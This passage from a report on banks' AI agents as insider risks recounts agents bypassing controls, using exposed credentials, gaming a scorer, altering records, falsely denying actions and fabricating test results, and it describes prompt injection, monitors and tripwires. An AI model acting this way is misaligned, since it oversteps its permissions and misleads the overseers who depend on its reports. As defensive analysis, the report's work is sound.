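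OpenAI's report of October 20 described two recent cases in which agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News. The agents appear to have been doing everyday work inside OpenAI rather than taking a hacking test. OpenAI suggested a possibly "benign" explanation, that the agents might simply have been too persistent in completing their work, but acknowledged that it had no satisfying one.

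The harm was much smaller than at Hugging Face, but the circumstances were closer to those in a bank, where agents also have legitimate access and receive routine instructions from employees. One of the two agents then falsely denied what it had done, so investigators could not rely on its account and needed separate records of its actions.

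## Whether a bank should treat its agent as an insider

Insider risk is the risk of harm from someone or something that already has legitimate access to an organization's systems. Banks have dealt with it for as long as they have had employees. A clerk who looks up a neighbor's balance out of curiosity is an insider risk, and so is one who accidentally emails a customer list to the wrong address.

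Like an employee, a bank's in-house agent has legitimate access, but not every problem with an agent resembles a problem with an employee. The agent's software can contain an ordinary bug, or a criminal can take control of the agent. These cases differ in what access exists at the start and where the harmful step comes from.

| Kind of incident | Access at the start | Source of the harmful step | Example with the loan agent |
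|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attack | None | A person or program outside the bank | A thief guesses a loan officer's password and downloads the bakery's file |
| Software fault | Legitimate | An error in written code | The wrapper saves the note in another customer's file |
| Hijacked agent | Legitimate | A criminal, through text the agent reads | Hidden text in a tax return tells the agent to email the file to a stranger |
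| Agent acting as an insider | Legitimate | The agent's own choice of steps | The agent can't find a tax return and searches records outside its task |

Taken literally, insider risk covers everything in the table except the outside attack, though security teams do count an employee whose account a criminal has taken over as a "compromised" insider. Banks already have people who deal with bugs and people who deal with criminals. Harm from the agent's own choice of steps is the newer problem, and the one where comparing the agent to an employee might help.

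Criminals can hide commands in support tickets, system logs or pasted text, according to American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center*, and an agent that reads them may take unauthorized actions. The bank's records could show the same login doing the same thing whether the agent was hijacked or acting on its own, so investigators also need to see what the agent had read.

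### Who makes the comparison

Most of the people who call agents insiders work in or write about computer security. DTEX (2026), a company that sells insider-risk software, calls them "privileged insiders". SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* draws the same lesson from the July incident, and AI4FIs, a newsletter for financial firms, presents the idea in *Treat an agent like an inside threat*. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* quotes the blunter claim that an agent drifting from its owner's intent is "indistinguishable from an insider attack". That goes too far, because an attack normally involves a wish to do harm and the July agents were pursuing a test score, though the difference may not matter much to the victim.

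No US bank appears to have publicly called its agents insiders. Reuters described banks bringing agents into identity and access management, which also covers employees. This treats agents like employees for administrative purposes, but it doesn't show that banks view them with the suspicion that "insider" implies.

Banks disagree on whether to call AI agents employees. BNY calls its agents "digital employees". JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, dated the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, advises firms against "framing AI agents as 'synthetic employees'". The bank wants firms to make sure they can trace each action to an agent and hold a person accountable for it.

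JPMorganChase still accepts much of the substance. It distinguishes agents from service accounts, which are logins for software that follows fixed instructions, and calls agents "decision-capable actors" working under delegated authority. The consulting firm Deloitte similarly suggests that banks treat agents as "active operators" within their systems. A bank that prefers either phrase to "insider" can still adopt much the same controls.

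### The argument and its premises

The case for treating an agent as an insider runs as follows:

1. Capable agents have taken harmful steps that nobody directed.
2. Banks run agents on models of similar capability.
3. Those agents have legitimate access to the banks' systems.
4. Checks at a bank's outer boundary are therefore not enough.

OpenAI concedes that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", and cited the July incident as evidence. Its staff had told the agents to hack something, but not Hugging Face.

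A case from training is more relevant to a bank because the task had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a practice social media site. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored the computer it was running on, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to give itself full control, and changed the time. It received a reward for this, so training reinforced the behavior. Nobody was harmed, but an office worker who took over a server to correct a date would be expected to explain why.

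Whether banks run agents on models of similar capability depends on what "capability" includes. Banks have access to the underlying models. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* reported that JPMorgan's internal AI platform can use OpenAI's models and that more than 200,000 employees began using the platform within eight months of its 2024 launch. National Mortgage News' *Anthropic launches bank-friendly AI agents, vendor alliances* reported that banks helped Anthropic develop the agents it began selling this year. OpenAI described the research model behind most of the July attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. The other unreleased model, which took over OpenAI's own research servers, came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI has since released. That model and Astra had different post-training, the later stage of training that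 shapes much of a model's behavior.

But an agent can only act through its tools. The July agents could run commands, write programs and install software. The loan agent can fetch a folder, do arithmetic and save a note, and a better model would not by itself let it attack anything. Coding agents are much closer to the July agents, and banks have those too. Citi has given agents to its software development teams, according to American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI*. The premise is therefore strong for a coding agent and fairly weak for the loan agent, even if both run on the same model.

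Legitimate access is the easiest premise to accept, since an agent without any would be useless. But permissions alone do not solve the problem this access creates. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) warns that actions can each be authorized and still combine to produce an unintended outcome. For example, an agent might have permission to read the bakery's accounts and to send email, but nobody may have considered what happens if it does one and then the other.

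OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for the package service, and it found that the agents built their first message board with those credentials, without exploiting any flaw. At that point they were insiders misusing access they were supposed to have, though they were later outside attackers to Hugging Face. A bank worried about its own agents should therefore pay at least as much attention to what went wrong inside OpenAI as to the break-in at Hugging Face.

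A bank's outer boundary cannot keep out an agent that has legitimate access. This follows almost directly from what legitimate access means, so the conclusion is safe but rather modest. It would also apply to a faulty program or a hijacked agent, and it would be true even if the July incident had never happened.

The laboratory incidents are evidence that an agent may look for a way around an internal control that blocks its task, whereas a conventional program would stop. The controls inside the bank therefore have to withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them as well as accidents. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reduced the problem to whether an organization could spot an AI operating inside its network and whether it could shut it down fast.

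### How much the July conditions matter

Banks run their agents differently from how OpenAI ran the ones that attacked Hugging Face. AI4FIs' *Two banks and escape* contrasts the incident with banks that had limited their agents to defined tasks. One such agent gathers client information during a phone call and recommends the next step, which shortens the average call by about a minute. OpenAI had weakened its safeguards for a hacking test and was mostly running a research model it never planned to release.

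OpenAI has since tested how much the safeguards reduce how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic instructions it gives research models with the wrapper and standing instructions from Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the Codex setup could reduce the tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its original level. In another passage, OpenAI credits the ChatGPT setup with a reduction of the same size, so it is unclear whether it tested one product or both.

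To use invented figures, a model that attacked outside systems in 200 of every 1,000 runs with the basic setup would do so in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 with the product setup. OpenAI published the ratio without the underlying rates, but it is still good evidence that the July agents were far more dangerous than agents running in a finished product would be. The essay *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* argues that if OpenAI left out its usual techniques for alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends), the incident shows a failure to apply them, not necessarily that they are inadequate.

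The finding is only partly reassuring for in-house agents, because the reduction came from the wrapper and the standing instructions, which a bank usually supplies when it builds its own agent. A bank that buys access to a model does not automatically get the Codex setup. It could do better than OpenAI by giving the agent fewer tools, or much worse by relying on two paragraphs of instructions.

A low rate can also produce regular incidents. If agents exceeded their authority in one task out of a million, a bank whose agents complete 100,000 tasks a day should expect a case about every ten days. Most would probably be trivial. The true rate for ordinary bank work is unknown, and nobody can work it out from a hacking test.

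The point about the research model is only partly right, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part too. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server and obtained temporary credentials there, but the server blocked its attempts to go further. Another Sol agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. But Sol was also running with reduced safeguards, so its behavior doesn't show what a bank's agent would do with full safeguards.

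### Harm in ordinary use

Incidents outside testing are better evidence on that question, although fewer of them are well documented. The best-known one involves Replit, which sells an AI coding assistant. ABA Banking Journal (2025), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, recounts how the assistant reportedly wiped a production database at the startup SaaStr during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The assistant then concealed this with fabricated reports, false test results and invented data that included 4,000 nonexistent users. It already had access to the database, so it did not need to hack anything. Many banks would recognize a situation in which a trusted user has too much access and a rule exists only as an instruction.

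OpenAI has had similar trouble with a model its own staff were using. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* discusses a model that kept circumventing its restrictions until the company paused even internal use. The two cases OpenAI reported in October, in which agents weakened its safety monitoring, also seem to have arisen from everyday work. These examples count against the objection that agents misbehave only when someone asks them to hack. A bank can't use them to estimate how often agents will misbehave, because companies count the failures they notice and rarely publish how many tasks went well.

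An agent can also do damage without disobeying anyone. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warned that an unexpected action taken to reach an assigned goal can create weaknesses that are hard to spot at the time, and that the problems can compound if the agent keeps working. For example, an agent that widens access to a folder to finish a report might produce a good report but leave the folder open until somebody notices.

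OpenAI called the July incident an outlier that depended on a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But impossible tasks are common in an office, where links expire, systems go down and customers forget to send their tax returns. OpenAI could not keep every training task solvable, partly because its infrastructure was unstable, and a bank that still depends on decades-old software is unlikely to do better. The other two conditions are easier to avoid, because a bank can stop an agent after a few failed attempts and prevent its agents from messaging each other.

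This evidence gives a bank good reason to assume that an agent able to run code or search widely may exceed its authority when something blocks its task, but much less reason to expect its loan agents to organize a break-in. The bank should match its precautions to each agent's tools and access, as JPMorganChase also recommends, rather than treat all agents with the same suspicion.

### Where an agent differs from an employee

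Managers who worry about a human insider look for a motive, such as debts, a grudge or a job offer from a competitor. An agent has none of these, and background checks and exit interviews don't help with it. DTEX notes that an agent may not fit the usual categories of malicious, compromised or careless insiders. "Careless" comes closest, but it poorly describes the July agents that recognized Hugging Face was out of bounds and continued anyway. The most useful warning sign for an agent is probably a task it cannot finish, and that was probably true in July too.

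Punishing an agent also has less effect than punishing an employee. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* argues that a model that keeps trying to get around a system deserves the same response as a person who does so: "They're fired." Locking the agent out is sound advice, but firing an employee also warns the others. Locking out one agent doesn't change how other agents on the same model behave unless the developer retrains the model, which a bank cannot do. If the fault lies in the model, the bank may have to replace it everywhere, not just withdraw one agent's login.

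The risk of getting caught affected the July agents, but not in the way a manager would want. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its answer by cheating, because they expected the scorer to disqualify it. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents warned newcomers not to look at the answers, and agents also tried to alter their own records. People who fear discovery sometimes alter records too, but most employees also fear losing their jobs, and many would not cheat in any case.

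Agents also work faster and in greater numbers than dishonest clerks, who need time to find accomplices and have to worry that one will talk. Within a few hours of the first message on the main July board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

Banks have long required two people to approve a risky transaction, because the second person may notice what the first missed or refuse to go along. This control is weaker when both approvers are copies of the same model, since the second may share the first's blind spots. A few of the July agents refused to join the attack, but most went along. JPMorganChase advises firms not to let agents automatically trust one another.

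An agent is easier to manage than a person in one respect, because a bank can give it the same staged opportunity to break the rules a thousand times before assigning it real work, and count how often it does so. JPMorganChase recommends this kind of testing for riskier uses, to find out whether an agent can be induced to act outside its authority. The bank would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier updated the model, because the new version might behave differently under the same login.

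The law also treats employees and agents differently. An employee who steals from customers can go to prison, and regulators can ban that person from banking. An agent cannot pay damages or serve a sentence, so responsibility stays with people and companies. ABA Banking Journal cites a case in which Air Canada had to pay compensation over its AI. That Canadian ruling does not bind American courts, but a US bank would be unwise to count on blaming its software. JPMorganChase says each agent should have an identifiable human owner who is accountable for its approved use, controls and material decisions. Calling the agent an employee could obscure the owner's accountability by suggesting that someone else is to blame.

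### A colleague's exposed password

Suppose the loan agent is still missing one of the bakery's tax returns. A copy is probably in the archive, but the agent's login does not open the archive. While searching the lending team's shared folder, which it is allowed to read, the agent finds a note where a colleague has written down their password. The agent's tools let it sign in to other systems. It uses the password to open the archive, copies the tax return into the bakery's folder, and reports that the application is complete.

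Something close to this happened during OpenAI's training in May. An agent on a scientific task needed a file from a protein database and could not find it in public searches. This agent did have permission to use the internet. According to OpenAI, it guessed that the file might be on Hugging Face and used another person's exposed credential to look for it there. The incident makes the case plausible, but it involved a research model in training and doesn't show that a commercial model would do the same at a bank.

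The agent has entered a system the bank had closed to it, and the archive's log lists the colleague as the person who opened the file. That remains true even if the loan officer is delighted with the agent's work and the customer gets the loan a day sooner.

This could easily look like an outside attack at first, though nobody outside the bank did anything. A security analyst who saw the colleague's login in use while the colleague was at lunch would suspect that someone had stolen it, and would probably lock the colleague's account while the agent kept working.

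The incident is hard to class as a software fault, even though the agent is software and the bank did not want this to happen. The wrapper ran the tools correctly, the shared folder enforced its permissions, and the archive accepted a valid password, so a programmer would find no faulty line of code to correct. Running the task again might not reproduce the problem, because the agent could report the missing return the next time. The bank could reasonably report a defect in the model to the supplier, but it would still have to secure its own systems in the meantime.

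If a criminal planted the note, with a line telling any agent that read it to use the password, then the agent was hijacked, because it was following the criminal's instruction, but it was not hijacked if the colleague wrote the note as a reminder. The archive's log would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart would require a record of what the agent had read and who had put it there.

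If the note was innocent, insider risk fits best. The agent had legitimate access to the folder and decided on its own to go further. Having the password did not entitle it to open the archive, just as having a colleague's key would not entitle a clerk to open the colleague's desk. A clerk who did the same to help a customer would also have broken the rules, and the bank would want to know about it even if the loan was sound.

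The bank might give the clerk a warning and some training, but with the agent it would have to change the password, check what else the agent had opened, and find out whether other copies had read the same note. OpenAI says it is now building training tasks that teach its models to stay within their permissions even when they find exposed credentials. Until a bank has tested how well this training works, it would do better to keep passwords out of shared folders.

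## Limiting what an agent can reach and how long it can work

A limit on the loan agent is more dependable if ordinary software enforces it, because the archive then refuses the agent's request whatever the model has concluded. A bank could instead tell the agent in its standing instructions never to use a colleague's password, and the agent would probably comply most of the time. But an instruction is only more text for the model to take into account, and many of the July agents noted that Hugging Face was out of bounds before they attacked it.

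Security specialists largely agree that some limits on an agent should be enforced outside the model. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes advice from companies and research groups to NIST, the US standards agency. Four of them, including the security company CrowdStrike, argued for at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. Another filing cited attacks that got past models' defenses more than 90% of the time. Some of these companies sell the layer they recommend, but government agencies give similar advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cybersecurity agencies in the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand helped write, recommends constraints that an agent cannot override. CISA (2026), one of the two American co-authors, announced the guidance on May 1,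 more than two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

### A separate identity and a human owner

A bank can only limit an agent's access if its systems can tell the agent apart from everyone else. The joint guidance advises giving each agent its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys, which are secret codes a program uses to prove its identity. The bank keeps a register of its agents, ties each identity to a role, and blocks any agent or key that isn't on the list. Staff periodically compare the register with the agents that are running, which is how a bank would find an agent that someone set up for a pilot and forgot about.

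Each agent also needs a named owner who is accountable for it, as BNY's agents have. The owner knows what the agent is for and can say whether it still needs a particular permission. Without an owner, permissions tend to accumulate, because removing one might break something and nobody is held responsible for leaving it in place.

Giving an agent a separate identity mainly makes the other controls possible. It prevents little harm by itself, since an agent with its own login and far too much access is still dangerous. The burden also grows with the number of agents. UBS's 12,700 personal agents would need 12,700 entries, and an employee who nominally owns fifty agents may not know what any of them did last week.

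Banks also have no finished US standard to follow. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked basic questions such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, the NCCoE, the NIST center responsible, was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the page's term for AI), and had not yet produced a practical guide.

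### When an agent borrows an employee's login

Suppose the loan officer's login opens 12 systems, because she also handles mortgages and sometimes covers for a colleague in debt collection. An agent running on her login can open all 12. Even if the bank has approved only two of them for the agent, the other ten will still accept the officer's login. The bank can't solve this by restricting what the login opens, because the officer needs that access for her own work.

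The borrowed login also makes any later investigation harder. If the log shows that the officer opened 400 customer files in an hour, she may well be right that the agent did it, but the log would look the same if she had done it herself. An employee who wanted to copy customer files could therefore blame the agent. The bank also can't lock out the agent without locking out the officer, just when it needs her help to work out what happened.

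An agent often works for one employee, and if it has a wholly independent login, it could show her files that she has no right to see. Booth and colleagues propose linking the user's identity to the agent's, and point to existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program act for a user with limited permissions and without the user's password. A bank could issue a credential that names both the agent and the employee. The records system would then open a file only if both had permission, and the log would show that the agent had opened it on the employee's behalf.

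The main expense is likely to be old software. A records system that accepts only one username and password can't process a credential with two names on it, so the bank has to replace the system or put a newer program in front of it.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Once the agent has its own identity, it can receive a credential that covers only the current task. At 10:00 the loan agent gets a credential that opens the bakery's folder and the credit-report service and expires at 10:30. If the agent leaves a copy in a note, anyone who finds the note at 11:00 can't use the credential. Agents could use the 14 Hugging Face credentials they found on the public internet in July only because those credentials still worked.

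The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want systems to check permission at every request, not just when the agent starts. They describe a hypothetical customer-support agent that gets its approval once, at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool the agent uses, and the agent, still relying on the old approval, calls sensitive account functions. Checking each request could have blocked those calls.

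A rough way to measure the benefit is to multiply the number of systems an agent can open by the hours it has access to them. In an invented example, a loan-file agent with standing access to 12 systems exposes 12 × 24 = 288 system-hours a day, including idle hours. If the same agent has access to only 2 systems for 30 minutes per task, it exposes 2 × 0.5 = 1 system-hour per task.

| Invented case | Calculation | System-hours a day |
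|---|---|---|
| Standing access to 12 systems | 12 × 24 | 288 |
| Task access, 40 files a day | 40 × 2 × 0.5 | 40 |
| Task access, 300 files a day | 300 × 2 × 0.5 | 300 |

At 40 files a day, the bank has cut exposure by 86%. At 300 files a day, exposure is slightly higher than it was with standing access. That seems absurd, and it happens partly because the measure counts overlapping tasks separately, even though two systems can't be open for more than 48 hours a day in total. The measure also treats a credential that gives access to one folder the same as one that gives access to the whole archive, though the first is much less dangerous.

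Systems also differ in value. Suppose the two systems the agent still needs hold customers' financial records, and the other ten hold product brochures, branch opening hours and similar information. If the bank gives each sensitive system a weight of 20 and each of the others a weight of 1, standing access scores 50 × 24 = 1,200 a day. Task access at 40 files a day scores 40 × 40 × 0.5 = 800. The reduction is now only a third, because most of the access the bank removed carried little risk. System-hours are a reasonable way to find agents with access they don't use, but a poor way to compare the risk of two agents.

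Deciding in advance what access an agent will need is harder. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and leave the question open. A bank can start with very little access and add more when the agent is refused, but every refusal delays a customer, and the July agents looked for other routes when they were blocked. It is probably safer to pass a refused task to a person. The joint guidance also says that agents should never be able to change their own permissions.

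Even a well-chosen list goes out of date. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, told Daly that companies should reassess their controls whenever they change an agent's model, tools, instructions or mandate. He also wants auditors to test the whole sequence of an agent's actions, including unexpected ones, not just each step.

### Passwords the agent cannot read

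The loan agent can use a system without seeing that system's password. The model outputs a request for the bakery's folder, and the wrapper passes it to a separate program that holds the passwords. That program signs in to the records system, fetches the folder and returns only the contents. The model can't repeat the password, save it in a note or pass it to another agent, because the password was never in the text it received.

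In the July incident, agents read 956 secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of the company's own security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool meant to catch it.

Hiding a password from an agent doesn't stop the agent from misusing the access it provides. An agent with a payments tool can send money to the wrong account without knowing the payments password. Hiding passwords also doesn't protect the ones people have left in emails, shared folders and old programs, which the bank has to find and change one by one. If the program that holds the passwords fails, every agent that depends on it stops, and if someone breaks into it, they may get all the passwords at once.

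### Separation from critical systems

A bank can also put its loan agents on a part of the network that has no route to the payments system. Even if an agent found a working payments password, it would have nowhere to enter it. This is a useful backstop for mistakes that other controls miss, such as a permission someone forgot to remove.

The joint guidance also recommends separating agents by function. One loan agent might read the documents customers submit, while another updates the bank's records and receives only the figures it needs. If a criminal hides instructions in a tax return, the agent that reads them can't change any records. But that agent might copy the instructions into what it passes on, so the bank also has to restrict what the second agent can receive, for example by allowing only numbers in certain fields.

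The usual weakness is an indirect route, such as the package service in July. OpenAI has since said it is restricting routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links, and preventing agents from changing their own network boundaries. Banks have many shared services, including file stores and login servers, and any that can be reached from both sides of an agent's network boundary is a possible way across it.

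Separation reduces an agent's usefulness more than most of the other controls do. BNY's agent for settlement queries is valuable because it pulls records from several systems, and it would be of little use if the bank cut it off from them. As a compromise, a bank can give an agent a read-only copy of the data. But if the copy is a day old, a customer who made a loan payment this morning will still look overdue.

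### Test environments cut off from production

Test environments need stricter separation because a bank knows least about the behavior of agents it is still testing. OpenAI now requires risky code from its models to run in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. It also limits network access both at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure.

The two layers help only if they can fail separately. Suppose each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, both layers will fail together 1 time in 10,000. If both depend on the same service, one flaw in that service can defeat them both, and the chance of this may be close to 1 in 100. OpenAI therefore calls for overlapping, independent controls and warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

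Isolation also weakens over time. A technician may open a connection to install an update and forget to close it, or two teams may each assume that the other has blocked the internet, much as Anthropic and its contractor did. OpenAI recommends continuously testing the barriers with AI agents that try to break through them. This would be sensible for a large bank, though it means directing an agent with hacking skills to attack the bank's own network.

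The main drawback for the bank is that invented loan applications are tidier than real ones, so an agent that handles them well may still struggle with a photograph of a crumpled tax return. Copying real applications into the test environment fixes this but puts customers' data at risk if the agent gets out. The joint guidance also warns that agents may behave differently during evaluation. It therefore recommends expanding an agent's access in stages after testing, and reducing that access if problems appear.

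### Caps on running time and work

Some agents waste resources without breaking any rule. Deloitte gives the example of a portfolio agent that runs through thousands of scenarios every few seconds and slows other critical systems. In another example, an agent that reconciles accounts and an agent that settles trades keep triggering each other, which delays trades across the bank. A cap on the number of actions would stop both problems.

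The July incident provides a second reason for caps. Agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to join the message board, which suggests that a cap can prevent some misbehavior as well as limit the damage. OpenAI had set some of those allowances far above what its customers can use. A bank can't use a hacking test to decide whether its loan agent should stop after ten minutes or an hour, so it would do better to look at its own records. If nearly all loan files take the agent less than eight minutes, an agent that has spent twenty on one file is probably stuck.

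Time limits don't prevent harm that happens in seconds, such as a wrong payment, so a payments agent also needs a limit on how much money it can move. Limits on individual agents may also fail to restrain a group, because one agent can pick up where another stopped, as happened in July. A bank could accidentally cause the same problem if its software automatically restarted a failed task with the previous agent's notes.

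Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also leave records inconsistent, with the bakery's address changed in one system but not in another. JPMorganChase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the bank's July letter to the Financial Stability Board, suggests checking whether an agent can avoid endless retries and then pause, return to a safe state or hand the task to a person. The agent also needs an acceptable way to fail, and OpenAI counts the lack of a safe exit among the causes of the July attack. The bank should accept "I could not complete this file because a tax return is missing" as a finished task for the loan agent, and should not judge the agent only by how many applications it completes.

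### Human approval and its cost

Even within these limits, an agent can make bad decisions. The obvious remedy is to have a person, known as a human in the loop, approve each action before it happens. Alternatively, a human on the loop supervises the agent and can step in, but doesn't approve every action. Prior approval can prevent a bad transfer, while a supervisor may discover it only afterwards but can still stop the next one by acting quickly.

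Requiring approval at every step can use up most of the time an agent saves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a loan officer takes 20 minutes to check a file by hand. The agent does it in ten steps, and the officer needs 90 seconds to understand and approve each one. The approvals take 15 minutes, so the agent saves only five. If the officer instead spends four minutes reviewing the finished file, the agent saves 16. If a supervisor spends four minutes on one file in ten, review time averages 24 seconds per file, but mistakes in the other nine go through unless something else catches them.

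Requiring frequent approval may not be very safe either. Deloitte warns of rubber-stamping in high-volume work, and an officer who has approved 300 steps in a row without finding a mistake is unlikely to read the next one closely. JPMorganChase suggests looking at patterns in what reviewers approve, change and override. A reviewer who approves each action in four seconds provides little protection, even though every approval is on record.

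It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that could do serious harm or would be hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records as examples. *How to unchain your agent* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) mentions an agent at Meta that nearly wiped a researcher's inbox after taking a request to "clean and declutter" too literally. Requiring approval before the first deletion would have prevented this, and the agent could still have sorted the messages without approval. For the bakery, the loan agent could read the folder and do the arithmetic alone, but a person should approve any email to the customer and decide whether to refuse the loan.

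The bank itself has to decide which actions need approval. The joint guidance says that designers or operators should make this decision rather than leave it to the agent. An agent that is trying hard to finish a task might otherwise treat a risky step as routine.

A second AI model can take over some of the reviewing. OpenAI's coding product has a mode in which another model examines actions that need extra permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on records from the July incident, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It costs much less than having a person read everything, and it avoids the problem of reviewers getting bored. But a reviewer that misses some dangerous actions is not good enough for large payments. The joint guidance suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and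 by a person as well when the stakes are high.

Banks had not settled this trade-off before the July incident. In March, Mousavizadeh and Ayles reported that fewer than half of the agent projects announced by 50 large banks were in full production, and that nearly three-quarters were for internal use. They blamed weak governance more than the technology and thought better risk management would eventually let banks run agents without a human in the loop.

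The security agencies are much more cautious. Their guidance says organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August after an agent went beyond what its user intended. Taken literally, the guidance would rule out much of what banks already do with agents, including the trades and transfers that UBS's agents carry out once an advisor approves them. Few banks are likely to give up these uses, but those that keep them should at least make sure advisors have time to read each request before approving it.

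## Watching an agent, stopping it and carrying on without it

Access limits and human approval make harm less likely but will not prevent all of it, and testing an agent before release cannot show everything it will do after deployment. Naresh Raheja, the former OCC official, made this last point and contrasted agents with traditional models, according to The News International. A traditional credit-scoring model returns a number. The number may become less accurate as customers change, but the model can't open a file or send an email, so testers have far fewer outcomes to consider.

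Rare behavior is also easy to miss in a test. Suppose the loan agent does something harmful in one file out of 10,000 (an invented figure). A test on 10,000 files would have a (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, chance of missing the problem. If the agent handles 400 real files a day, also an invented figure, it will do harm about once every 25 days. A test on 50,000 files would cut the chance of missing the problem to under 1%, but only if the test files resemble real ones, including odd cases the testers haven't thought of. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped in July.

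### What a bank can watch

The wrapper is a natural place to start monitoring, because every tool request passes through it. It can record what the loan agent requested, what came back and when. The bank's other systems keep records that don't depend on the wrapper. The login system records which credentials opened what, the network records how much data went where, and the lending system logs changes. OpenAI is setting up similar baseline monitoring across its research computers, with extra sensors on individual machines.

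The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends judging an agent's actions as a sequence. Installing a software package, looking up a credential and sending a request to an outside address can each look ordinary, and a bank can spot the break-in only by looking at them together. It therefore has to know which actions belong to the same task, which is simple when one agent works on one loan file but much harder when several agents share the work.

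A bank can also monitor a model's reasoning. OpenAI uses other AI models to read its agents' reasoning and actions and flag signs of deception, cheating, data theft or sabotage. This would have been useful in July, when agents trying to fool the automated scorer were "highly explicit" about it in their reasoning, according to OpenAI. A bank may see less of a model's reasoning, because AI companies often give customers only a summary. Future models' reasoning may also be less explicit.

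None of this catches an agent that stays within its permissions but does the job badly. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the FDIC who now runs a technology consultancy, described this risk to American Banker as a "quiet disaster", in which a model makes thousands of slightly wrong or discriminatory decisions a day for months. Finding such errors requires checking results. If staff redo 20 of the loan agent's 400 files by hand each day, and the agent gets 2% of files wrong, they will find a mistake every two or three days on average. They would need much longer to notice if the mistakes fell mostly on one group of customers.

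### Records the agent can't alter

An agent may falsely deny its actions, as one of OpenAI's did, so a bank needs records that the agent can't change. The systems the agent uses, rather than the agent itself, should write these records and send them straight to separate storage that the agent's login can't open.

For example, the loan agent might write in the bakery's file that a tax return is missing, then replace that with a note that the application is complete. The file would show only the second note, but investigators could use the separate record to see both notes, when each was written, and what the agent had read in between.

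This kind of separation seems to have worked at OpenAI. Agents tried to erase or alter their output and messages in July, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. The logs were very useful to investigators afterward, but they didn't help stop the attack because the monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running on that test.

Banks have good reason to stop agents from reading activity records as well as changing them, because the records contain customers' financial details and sometimes a password that somebody typed into the wrong field. An agent that can search the records could find that password. Curious employees could find it too, so the bank also has to restrict staff access and decide how long to keep the records, which are in effect a second copy of sensitive data.

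### Noticing an agent on an employee's login

Detecting an agent that uses an employee's credentials is harder, and in November banks were still studying how to do it. The records show the employee's name, so the bank has to look for circumstances that don't fit her. Her login might be active while she is on vacation, or it might come from a server that runs agents instead of her laptop.

Such signs are only a reason to ask, because the loan officer may be catching up on work from her hotel, or the technology department may have moved her to a different machine. A call to her would settle many cases. For sensitive systems, the bank can require her to confirm each login on her phone, which also blocks an agent that has only her password.

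A bank can identify unauthorized agent use more easily if it has already given every approved agent its own login. Any agent working under an employee's name alone is then breaking a rule, so the bank only has to establish that the user is an agent. If agents routinely run on employees' logins, the bank also has to work out whether that use was allowed.

Decoys can help too. OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. A bank's version might be a fake password that opens nothing. No task would require it, so any attempt to use it would deserve immediate attention, and false alarms should be few. But it would reveal only the agents that tried it.

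### The problem of false alarms

Suppose a bank's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The bank's monitoring software flags 99% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it catches 9.9 harmful actions a day and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alerts are for harmful actions.

Checking the day's roughly 1,010 alerts at five minutes each would take about 84 hours, more than ten people could do in a full working day. Analysts may also start closing alerts without thinking, as tired reviewers do when approving an agent's steps, and miss one of the ten that matter.

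The bank could require stronger evidence before the software raises an alarm, or it could monitor fewer kinds of action. The table compares these options, again with invented figures.

| Invented case | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 1,000,000 actions | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| Require stronger evidence, so that the software flags 80% of harmful actions and 0.01% of harmless ones | 100 | 8 | 7% |
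| Check only the 50,000 riskiest actions, at the original rates | 50 | 9.9 | 17% |

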